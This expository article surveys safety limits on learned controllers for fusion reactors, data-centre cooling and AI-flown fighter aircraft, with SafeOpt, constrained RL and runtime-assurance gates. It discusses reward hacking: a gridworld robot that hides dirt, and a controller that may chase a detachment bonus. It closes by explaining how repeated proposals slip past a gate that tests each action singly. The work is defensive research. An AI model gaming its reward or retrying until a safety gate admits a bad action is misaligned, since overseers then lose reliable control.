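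The cutoff and a strain limit would look similar in a program because each stops a run when a number crosses a threshold. A record of why each limit exists would help whoever revises them. Designers should not relax a limit that protects the machine, but they can relax one that only speeds up learning and see what behavior appears, which takes some computing time.

### Limits on newer plasma controllers

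Riedmiller reported on TalkRL that an experimenter at EPFL had already used the learned controller to produce a new plasma shape. Tracey and colleagues then worked on its accuracy, and their results show that improvements in simulation may not carry over to the real machine, TCV. In one task, the controller had to hold a simple shape for a second. A stricter reward cut the average error in the plasma's outline from 0.35 to 0.18 centimeters in simulation, but on TCV the error rose from 0.70 to 0.86 centimeters. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance that day was near the edge of the range they had used in training.

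A harder task required the controller to bring two special points of the magnetic field close together, forming a "snowflake". Its average error in placing them was 1.7 centimeters, compared with 3.7 for the 2022 version. Then the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and the controller lost control of it 0.58 seconds after taking over.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the first such controller on DIII-D, an American tokamak. It reached its targets from the first discharge without further tuning. Google DeepMind (2025) has been working on SPARC, a tokamak that will concentrate immense heat on a small area of its wall at full power. One aim is to search for ways of running it that combine high performance with a greater margin to the machine's limits. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic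 Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping in experiments on TCV with another neural-network method, but leaves routine operation to future work.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how designers now set the limits. It describes a controller trained for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, and so far tested only in simulation. The controller takes over a small round plasma that touches the inner wall, raises its current and density, detaches it from the wall and holds it in a requested shape.

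Some of the limits are in the action space. The controller cannot exceed a coil's rated current of 12.5 kiloamperes or change the current faster than the power supply allows. The central solenoid, the stack of coils in the middle of the doughnut, includes three pairs whose upper and lower coils always receive the same command. A conventional controller retains control of the one coil inside the vessel, which stabilizes the plasma vertically, so the learned controller has less freedom than the one on TCV.

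Other limits are in the reward. Each component of the reward scores one aim between 0 and 1, and several concern the machine, such as how close each coil is to its maximum current. The total is an average in which a score *r* has a weight proportional to *e*^(−5*r*), so low scores count most. With two components, a score of 0.9 for the plasma and 0.2 for the coils gives a total of about 0.22, whereas a plain average would give 0.55. The controller therefore cannot easily make up for a low coil score with a high plasma score.

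The third kind of limit ends the run if the plasma collapses, if its current is more than 50 kiloamperes from the target, if its outline is more than 20 centimeters from where it should be, or if the plasma touches the wall after detaching.

One of these rules deals with almost the same problem as the one in Lausanne. The central solenoid is meant to drive current through the plasma, but a controller could run some of its coils in a different direction from the rest to shape the plasma instead. Adishchev and colleagues kept the coils but end a run if the spread between the highest and lowest solenoid currents grows by more than 9.5 kiloamperes from its starting value. In the three runs they describe in detail, the spread grew by 3.5 to 4.6 kiloamperes, so the cap did not limit the controller in those runs. The reward also penalizes the spread, which may be why it stayed well below the cap.

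Even so, the controller stretched the plasma vertically much faster than the target required around the moment of detachment. Adishchev and colleagues argue that this makes the transition smoother and more stable, and that detaching may need a special shape. They may be right, and the behavior appeared in almost all of their trained versions. But the reward also adds a point for every step after the plasma has detached, as much as all the other components together can give. The controller might therefore stretch the plasma just to detach it sooner and earn more of this bonus. Retraining with a smaller bonus would help distinguish the two explanations.

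Adishchev and colleagues also measured where the controller works by running it once on each of 1,024 targets spread evenly over the range of shapes, currents and densities. It detached the plasma in 86 percent of runs and kept it detached until the end in 58 percent. It almost always detached the plasma when the target current was below 300 kiloamperes, but did so in only 59 percent of runs above that.

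The boundary between success and failure is close to a straight line. Detachment is likely when the plasma's radius in centimeters is more than about 0.204 times the current in kiloamperes, minus 37.8. At 350 kiloamperes, it is likely above a radius of about 34 centimeters. Adishchev and colleagues believe that most of the failures beyond the line involve targets that the machine could not reach anyway without extra heating. The line marks a validated envelope in a fairly literal sense, though the evidence for it comes from a simulator. The envelope covers which targets people may request, not how the controller may reach them.

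## Data centre cooling: exploring outward from settings known to be safe

The fusion team trained its controller in a simulator because TCV could run for only a few seconds at a time. Cooling plants run all year, so a controller can learn from the real equipment, provided something keeps it from overheating the building while it learns. Google let its controller choose freely within limits that human operators had set. A method called SafeOpt also uses its own measurements to calculate how far such limits can safely move.

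### Google's cooling controller

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centers, and human operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but that applying the recommendations took too much effort. The operators asked whether they could get similar energy savings without applying the settings by hand, and Google gave the system direct control.

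Every five minutes, the controller reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discards any action whose effect it can't predict with confidence. From the rest, it picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out. A similar run-time check protects AI-flown fighter aircraft. Operators can take over at any moment, and the plant then returns to its ordinary rules.

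When direct control began, the plants used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than in the past. Nine months later the improvement was about 30 percent, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to the extra data. That is plausible, but a comparison with past performance can't distinguish the effect of the controller's learning from the effects of other changes at the sites.

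The controller also surprised the plants' operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, described how it learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This is a clear case of beneficial novelty, since it saved energy within the operators' limits and they could see why it worked. A rule that kept the water at its normal temperature would have blocked it.

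Google deliberately confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings. They expected to widen the range as the technology matured, but don't estimate the lost savings. The confidence filter probably gave up some savings too, because it partly selects against novelty. An action unlike anything in the data tends to get a low confidence score whether it is good or bad.

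### What the limits blocked in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of such limits. Luo and colleagues adapted Google's approach to two plants managed with Trane Technologies, a building-controls company. One plant cooled part of a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller, BCOOLER, alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers compared the two controllers during hours with similar weather and cooling load, and ignored the first two hours after each handover.

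BCOOLER saved about 9 percent of the energy at the university and 13 percent at the mixed-use complex. Comparing it with Trane's controller is a better test than comparing it with past performance, and a demanding one, because Trane had tuned the controller beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were only two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

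Every five minutes BCOOLER considered about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. It had to respect 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which a program can enforce exactly. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, such as a water temperature, and these required a prediction. Ten neural networks each made one, and BCOOLER rejected an action unless

*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*,

where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* is the spread among the ten networks and *u* is the limit. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, an action that only just passed would still break the limit about 16 percent of the time. The facility managers could tolerate small violations of these 24 constraints, but a plant where one violation is a disaster would need a wider margin.

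In 95 percent of its decisions, BCOOLER penalized actions whose energy use was uncertain. In the other 5 percent, it favored promising but uncertain actions to learn about them, choosing only from actions that had passed the filter.

This small amount of exploration was essential. Trane's controller had generated about ten times as much data as BCOOLER, but its rules were fixed, and many of its settings never changed. Networks trained on that data often predicted energy use from the plant's condition alone, regardless of the settings. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own data. Months of safe operation had provided good evidence about the usual settings but almost none about any others, so an envelope based on that record could have grown only if someone tried new settings.

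Several of the limits were too tight. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, so control returned to Trane's rules. At other times Trane's controller took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but was forbidden to take, and the engineers relaxed the constraints responsible. The engineers could easily recognize these false rejections because a trusted controller was already taking the forbidden actions. This comparison would not have revealed a limit that blocked a good action Trane's controller never took.

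The designers used hand-written rules instead of the learned model for some decisions, including how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The number of chillers running affects energy use a good deal. In data from one plant, two chillers used more energy than one at a low cooling load but less at a high load. There may be a better way to schedule chillers, but BCOOLER could not have found it under these rules. The trials were too short to compare different versions of the system, so nobody knows how much this restriction affected energy savings.

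Within its limits, BCOOLER found a strategy that resembles the one Fuenffinger described. Trane's controller used a fixed target for the temperature of the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. BCOOLER usually set a lower target, which increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more.

BCOOLER also had a habit that could be mistaken for cheating. It set a chiller to 47°F, although the water supplied to the buildings had an upper limit of 45°F. The sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, so a setting of 45°F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER was trying to keep the water as warm as the limit allowed, and setting the chiller to 47°F brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45°F.

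Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was faulty, the water was too warm and the controller had broken the limit without registering a violation. BCOOLER could not have distinguished the two cases because the readings are the same in both, but a technician with a calibrated thermometer could have done so in minutes.

### Newer cooling systems

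In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a controller on the logs of a working data center, without any exploration on the real plant, and then used it to run the center's air-cooling units. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14 to 21 percent of the cooling energy without violating any safety or operating limit.

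An algorithm that learns from logs can easily overrate actions the logs don't contain, so most methods penalize departures from the logged behavior. Zhan and colleagues note that this penalty often makes the methods too conservative. To make better predictions in conditions the logs barely cover, their method relies partly on the physical law that the equations of motion should still hold with time reversed. They compared it with other methods on a test rig of 22 servers, because the comparison might cause failures that would be unacceptable in a commercial data center.

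Spreading the load across several fans saves energy, partly because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power.

*Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that a controller learning on live equipment could safely regulate a Google server floor within a few hours. Meta trains its controllers in a simulator instead. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average reductions of 20 percent in fan energy and 4 percent in water use in one pilot region.

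These percentages are hard to compare. Meta's 20 percent applies to supply fans, while BCOOLER's 9 and 13 percent apply to whole chiller plants. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. The best-known figure, Google's reduction of up to 40 percent in 2016, drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). None of the figures shows how much more a system would have saved with looser limits.

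### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

At Google and Trane, people decided when to relax a limit. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this decision into a calculation in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). *Safe exploration* means trying new actions to learn while keeping the chance of harm below a set limit.

Let *x* be a setting and *f*(*x*) its unknown performance, which SafeOpt can measure only with noise. A setting is safe if *f*(*x*) is at least a threshold *h*. SafeOpt looks for the best setting without ever trying an unsafe one. It needs at least one setting already known to be safe to start from, because otherwise its first trial might be unsafe.

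After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to give similar results. For every setting *x*, the model gives an estimate *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*), which grows with distance from past trials. SafeOpt turns these into a confidence interval, *μ*(*x*) ± √*β* *σ*(*x*), where a larger *β* widens the interval and makes the search more cautious. It also keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the lower bound *ℓ*(*x*) never falls.

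The last ingredient is a number *L*, the most that *f* can change per unit of distance between settings. SafeOpt admits a new setting *x* if some setting *x*′ in the safe set satisfies

*ℓ*(*x*′) − *L* · *d*(*x*′, *x*) ≥ *h*,

where *d* is the distance between them. This means that *x* would still be safe even if performance were as low as the data allow at *x*′ and then fell as steeply as possible on the way to *x*.

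Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower bound at *x*′ = 2 is 3, and *L* is 1.5. Performance would have to fall by 3 to become unsafe, which takes a distance of at least 3/1.5 = 2. SafeOpt can therefore certify every setting up to *x* = 4. If it then tries 4 and finds a lower bound of 1.5, it can certify settings up to 5. A lower bound of 0.6 at 5 would extend the safe region only to 5.4, so the steps shrink as performance approaches the threshold.

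SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two groups of safe settings. The first contains settings that might still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every other safe setting's lower bound. The second contains settings that could enlarge the safe set if they performed as well as their upper bound allows. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest confidence interval across both groups.

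The second group matters because a search that only tries settings likely to perform well can stop expanding too early. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler method, Safe-UCB, which always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. It sometimes got stuck because it never tried the mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that it had to test before it could reach better ones beyond. BCOOLER explores more like Safe-UCB, since it favors promising actions and does not deliberately test the edge of what it may do.

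The user chooses a failure probability *δ*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and, after enough trials, it identifies a setting within a chosen margin of the best one it could safely reach. This guarantee depends on *L* being large enough, *f* being as smooth as the model assumes, and *β* being large. The theorem sets *β* to at least 300*γ* log³(*t*/*δ*), where *t* is the number of trials and *γ* measures how much the trials could reveal about *f*. With *γ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.05, the interval on the first trial extends about 90 standard deviations either way. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that very conservative intervals slow the algorithm considerably. The formal guarantee no longer applies if the intervals are much narrower.

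The original tests of SafeOpt used simulated functions and recorded data. One data set came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings safely, while an ordinary search soon chose unsafe ones.

In another test, on film ratings, SafeOpt started from one viewer's top rating for *Return of the Jedi* and recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer rated above the threshold. The ordinary search recommended a more varied list, and its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold.

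*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a physical four-rotor drone, starting from parameters known to be safe. It defined a safe controller as one whose performance stayed above a threshold. That definition works when the danger is poor performance, but it would have approved the fusion controller's use of the wrong coils, which performed well while straining the machine. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) uses a later version of SafeOpt that models each safety constraint separately from performance. This could have kept the strain within bounds, but only if someone had thought to measure it.

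### Good settings beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose that in the example all settings between 6 and 7 are unsafe and the best setting is 9. SafeOpt will never reach 9. Performance falls to 0 at 6 and cannot change faster than *L*, so at any safe setting *x*′ below 6 it is at most *L*(6 − *x*′). The certified distance from *x*′ is therefore at most 6 − *x*′, so more trials will bring the safe set closer to 6 but never past it.

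No amount of data on the near side can correct this false rejection. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this and promise only the best reachable setting. In their simulated tests, the ordinary search with no safety rule found better settings on average than the best SafeOpt could have reached, but also tried many unsafe ones.

An engineer who already knows that 9 is safe can add it to the starting set. GoSafe, which Dominik Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, is for cases where nobody knows this. It monitors the system during a trial instead of evaluating only the final result. For a robot arm, this means tracking position and speed during a trial of the uncertified setting. If the arm comes close to a state from which recovery can no longer be predicted with confidence, GoSafe switches to a backup setting known to work from the arm's current state. If the trial finishes without a switch,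 the new setting counts as safe, and exploration can spread outward from it. A later version, GoSafeOpt, worked on a real robot arm.

The extra assumption is that someone can see danger coming and interrupt the trial. The sensors must measure the relevant state, the state must not change too much between readings, and a backup must be able to recover the system. A server room that warms over several minutes might meet these conditions. The fusion machine probably would not, because its controller had no measurement of strain and switching to another controller does not undo wear on the coils. SafeOpt doesn't need to interrupt trials, but it can't explore the distant region.

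### When *L* or the model is wrong

If *L* is too small, SafeOpt certifies harmful settings. With *L* = 0.5 in the example, the lower bound of 3 at *x*′ = 2 would certify everything up to 8, including the unsafe settings between 6 and 7. SafeOpt refuses safe settings when *L* is too large. With *L* = 6, the same measurement certifies settings only up to 2.5, and if the equipment accepts only whole-number settings, exploration never starts.

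*L* is hard to choose because it describes a function that nobody has measured yet. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* calls this kind of assumption an additional critical parameter, and proposes a method that relies directly on the Gaussian process instead. Sui and colleagues also suggest a variant that certifies a setting when its own lower bound is above the threshold. BCOOLER's filter works in much the same way, but uses ten networks in place of the Gaussian process. Relying on the model removes the need to guess *L*, but makes safety depend entirely on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If real performance drops sharply where the model predicts a gentle slope, the intervals will be too narrow and the algorithm may try an unsafe setting.

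Once SafeOpt classifies a setting as safe, it never reverses that decision, even if the plant changes. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, chillers lost capacity as dirt and mineral scale built up, and readings jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. A setting that was safe in spring might therefore not be safe in August. SafeOpt also treats each trial as separate, but switching off a chiller restricts what the plant can do for the next two hours.

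The original SafeOpt has to keep bounds for every combination of settings, and even a coarse grid over BCOOLER's 12 settings has about 10 million combinations. It therefore seems better suited to tuning a few parameters of a stable machine than to running a whole cooling plant.

### Penalties instead of limits

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the system receives a reward and a separate cost for harmful behavior. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays below a limit. A common method is to multiply the cost by a weight, *λ*, and subtract the result from the reward. If *λ* is fixed, the designer has to decide how much reward a violation is worth.

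Zhan and colleagues used this general kind of penalty. For each temperature sensor, their reward subtracts a multiple of ln(1 + *e*^(*T* − *ρ*)), where *T* is the temperature and *ρ* the safety threshold. Before weighting, this penalty is about 0.007 at five degrees below the threshold, 0.7 at the threshold and 5 at five degrees above it. The reward therefore favours staying well below the threshold, but a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh a violation. Luo and colleagues chose their filter partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings.

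A system trained with penalties also sometimes has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that constrained policy optimization, a well-known method of this type, gives no safety guarantee during learning. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it could be reason enough not to use the method on a real cooling plant. Later work added a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment to restrict what the system may try.

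*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested whether a penalty can stop specification gaming. A simulated robot on a five-by-five grid could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor could not distinguish the two. A robot trained only on the sensor's score hid dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending a run with undelivered dirt. The retrained robot achieved the same sensor score, never used the rug, and delivered two of the four pieces.

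This is encouraging, but the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. It still ended its run carrying a piece of dirt it had not delivered, which Osei's rule counts against it.

Osei also proves that in this small world the gain in the sensor's score equals the number of pieces delivered plus the total cost. If designers capped the cost at *K*, the number delivered could fall at most *K* below the gain in the score. Osei did not run this stricter version. The proof works because the cost covers every way of improving the score without delivering dirt, but a designer can rarely list all of these in advance. The bound also doesn't require any useful work, since a robot that never touches the dirt satisfies it.

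## AI-flown fighter aircraft: a safety gate with a backup controller

A fighter aircraft flying low may have only a second or two to correct a mistake, while a server room that is getting too warm usually allows more time. The US military was still able to let learned controllers fly a fighter in mock combat and choose their own maneuvers, because a separate, much older safety system was ready to take over at any moment.

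### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams train programs to fight simulated dogfights, close-range battles between aircraft. DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the competition, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). In the August 2020 final, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

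Heron's program won mostly with head-on gun attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program turned straight toward its opponent at the start of each fight, fired as the two aircraft approached each other, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

Human pilots may not practice close head-on gun attacks. The U.S. Air Force's training rules, *AFI11-214* (2020), require an attacker inside 9,000 feet to stop any gun attack at an aspect of more than 135 degrees. Pilots measure aspect from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is head-on. Aircraft must also normally stay at least 500 feet apart. A later edition, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), keeps both limits.

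The Center for Public Integrity gives two reasons for keeping aircraft apart. One is to prevent accidents in training. The other is that a pilot who destroys a target at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. If training accidents were the only concern, the head-on attack might be a good combat tactic that a peacetime rule had kept pilots from discovering, but debris is also a danger in war.

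The simulator also made the attack easier than it would be in reality. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the programs had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, and passing within 100 feet of another jet depends heavily on that information. Banger's usual tactics were poorly suited to an opponent that ignored the training rules. In the fifth fight, Banger survived the first passes by maneuvering sharply out of the opponent's plane of motion, but still lost. His unfamiliarity with such an opponent may therefore explain part of the score, although one fight is weak evidence. A simulator with debris and realistic sensor errors could have tested the tactic further at little cost.

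DeMay and colleagues faced a related problem when they trained their own programs as practice opponents. Shaping rewards, like the points for targets in CoastRunners, would have sped up learning. But they invite exploits, and they can keep a program from finding the best strategy because the developer has already specified part of the solution. The team relied mostly on self-play and on scenarios that gradually approached the real task.

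### Learned agents on a real aircraft

The next step was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that learned agents flew it in 12 flight tests between December 1 and 16, 2022. Some agents fought simulated opponents at close range, and others from beyond visual range.

The school kept the aircraft's existing "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s according to The Air Current, rather than trying to prove that the agents were safe. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the agent independently. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said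 that every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

This arrangement let engineers switch from one agent to another in minutes. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting them update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which took place from December 2022 to September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). That pace would hardly have been possible if every change had required a new safety argument for the whole aircraft.

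In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers and then moved to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second apart. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights.

That is a good result, but it concerns the pilots' switch, not the automatic trips. To judge how many sound maneuvers the system interrupted, a reader would need to know how often the trips disengaged an agent and what the agent was about to do each time.

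The limits also didn't cover everything pilots cared about. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that built the agents, describes early test flights in which the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The rule probably also steers agents away from fast, close attacks like Heron's, including any that would work in combat.

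Testing has continued with work on missile evasion, again with test pilots aboard, as The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports a total of 27 intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that another program that month tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits the user sets.

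DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use several such aircraft to test agents in fights beyond visual range.

### How the gate and the backup controller work together

Engineers call this kind of protection *runtime assurance*, because it checks a system's behavior during operation instead of proving beforehand that it will behave well. In the *Simplex* design, a standard version from the 1990s, an unverified controller proposes an action, and a safety gate checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still recover the aircraft afterward. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes over.

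Many fighters already have a suitable backup maneuver. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic systems that predict a collision with the ground, roll the aircraft until its wings are level, and pull up.

A simpler gate that only looks ahead for a crash can miss the point at which the backup can no longer prevent one, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 400 feet per second, and the backup can reduce its descent rate by 100 feet per second every second. Leveling off then takes four seconds and 800 feet. At 700 feet, the aircraft is already too low for the backup to save it. But a gate with a one-second lookahead would detect no crash, because after another second of diving the aircraft would still be 300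 feet above the ground. A longer lookahead would detect this crash, but Miller and colleagues point out that any fixed lookahead can miss a disaster that takes longer to unfold.

The sound method uses a *recoverable set*, a set *R* of states with two properties:

- No state in *R* is unsafe.
- From any state in *R*, the backup's next action leads to another state in *R*.

The gate admits a proposed action only if it leads to a state in *R*. An aircraft that starts in *R* stays there, because the gate checks every action of the unverified controller and the second property ensures that the backup's actions keep the aircraft in *R*. In the example, the gate would allow another second of diving from 1,300 feet, since the aircraft would end at 900 feet and the backup needs 800. It would refuse the same action at 1,100 feet.

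This argument depends on the aircraft, the limits and the backup, but not on how the unverified controller chooses its actions. The controller can therefore try a maneuver that no pilot has ever flown, without anyone deciding in advance whether it is a good one. Checking that the aircraft stays within its limits is much easier than judging the merit of a novel choice, as a reviewer of Move 37 would have to do. Reviewers can study the maneuver afterward using flight data.

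The gate protects only against hazards that someone has listed as unsafe. A recoverable maneuver can still be a bad tactic or cause slow damage that no limit covers, as the fusion controller in Lausanne did to its machine. The model of the aircraft must also be accurate. If the backup reduced the descent rate by only 80 feet per second every second, leveling off from the same dive would take 1,000 feet, and the gate would have allowed a fatal action at 1,300 feet.

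Singletary and colleagues tested a less abrupt design, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. Its software repeatedly simulates the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over immediately. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path and checks that the path ends in a condition the backup can maintain, such as level flight. For the aircraft diving from 900 feet, the smallest margin would be 100 feet above the ground. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes more of the backup's command into the pilot's. A number *λ* sets the mixture, with 0 leaving the pilot's command unchanged and 1 replacing it with the backup's.

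The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and flight area. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. That is a demanding test, though the pilot was a human and not a learned agent. Blending may preserve more of an unusual maneuver than a complete takeover would, but it also produces a command that the agent did not choose, so a maneuver that depends on precise timing might fail.

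Test teams can also use several protections together. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft in its area, safety trips would enforce a smaller flight envelope, and a safety pilot could take control at any time. Researchers still favor the basic design for newer systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate large general-purpose AI models.

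### How a cautious gate wastes good maneuvers

The gate blocks any action the backup couldn't recover from, even if the unverified controller could recover easily. Suppose the learned agent in the diving example can pull up twice as hard as the backup. It then needs only 400 feet to level off, so it could safely dive to 500 feet. The gate will always prevent that dive because the backup needs 800 feet to level off.

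Miller and colleagues give an extreme version with three states, here called home, away and crash. The unverified controller alternates between home and away forever. The backup can stay at home, but it crashes if it takes over at away. Only home is recoverable, so the gate refuses to let the unverified controller leave, although that controller would never have crashed. A backup that could handle the away state would remove this false rejection without changing the gate or the unverified controller. In practice, improving the backup may therefore allow more useful novelty than improving the unverified controller.

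A related method, *shielding*, relaxes the requirement. A shield admits an action if *some* way of continuing would keep the system safe, even if a particular backup would not follow it. In the example, it would allow the move to "away", provided the next action leads back to "home". But someone has to compute which actions are safe from each state. Miller and colleagues explain that this means solving a kind of game with a model of the system, which can take a lot of computation.

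They used simulations to measure how much a cautious gate reduces use of the untrusted controller. Their comparison gate deliberately overestimates the set of states that the untrusted controller could reach, and gives control to the backup if any of those states is unacceptable. They also trained a gate by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each step on which it let the untrusted controller act and heavily penalizing any safety violation. The table gives the average share of time each gate used the untrusted controller over 100 randomized runs.

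| Simulated task | Comparison gate | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a leader on a circular path | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four aircraft following a leader in formation | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither gate allowed a violation in these runs. This means the comparison gate often overrode the untrusted controller unnecessarily in three of the five tasks. It did better than the learned gate in the other two, which Miller and colleagues attribute to the learned gate's incomplete training.

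In a separate set of tests from chosen starting positions, the comparison gate allowed a violation in one of the car-following runs, even though it used the untrusted controller only about 15 percent of the time. The learned gate allowed no violations.

The learned gate's penalty addresses a problem that arose with cooling systems, where a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh a violation. Miller and colleagues set the penalty at *r*/(*γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*)), where *r* is the largest single-step reward, *γ* is the factor that discounts rewards at each step, and *n* is the number of steps in a run. For the car, *γ* = 0.995 and *n* = 150, so the penalty is about 420 times the largest single-step reward. They prove that with a penalty of this form, the best possible gate is also safe, if a safe gate exists.

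However, training does not always find the best possible gate, so Miller and colleagues tested the trained versions and kept a safe one that performed well. For a real aircraft, these tests would be weaker evidence than the recoverable-set argument, because the gate would itself be a learned component tested only in simulation.

More use of the untrusted controller is not necessarily better, either. When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the learned gate for keeping the car near its intended position, the gate used the untrusted controller only 5.6 percent of the time. That crude controller always applied full acceleration or full braking. The shares in the table measure how much freedom a gate allows, not whether that freedom is beneficial.

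### Why retries defeat a gate that tests actions singly

The X-62A team could change its agents within hours because the safety case depended on the gate. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues work out when this is justified. They use *generator* for whatever proposes actions, such as a learned policy or a language model that writes plans.

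Many gates test each proposed action separately, using a statistical test or a learned estimate of danger. Suppose such a test wrongly admits a bad action 5 percent of the time. If the generator proposes one bad action, the chance of admitting it is 0.05. But modern generators often try again after a refusal. If every proposal is bad and the test's errors are independent, the chance of admitting at least one of *k* proposals is

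1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The generator does not have to be hostile. It only has to keep proposing different actions until one passes.

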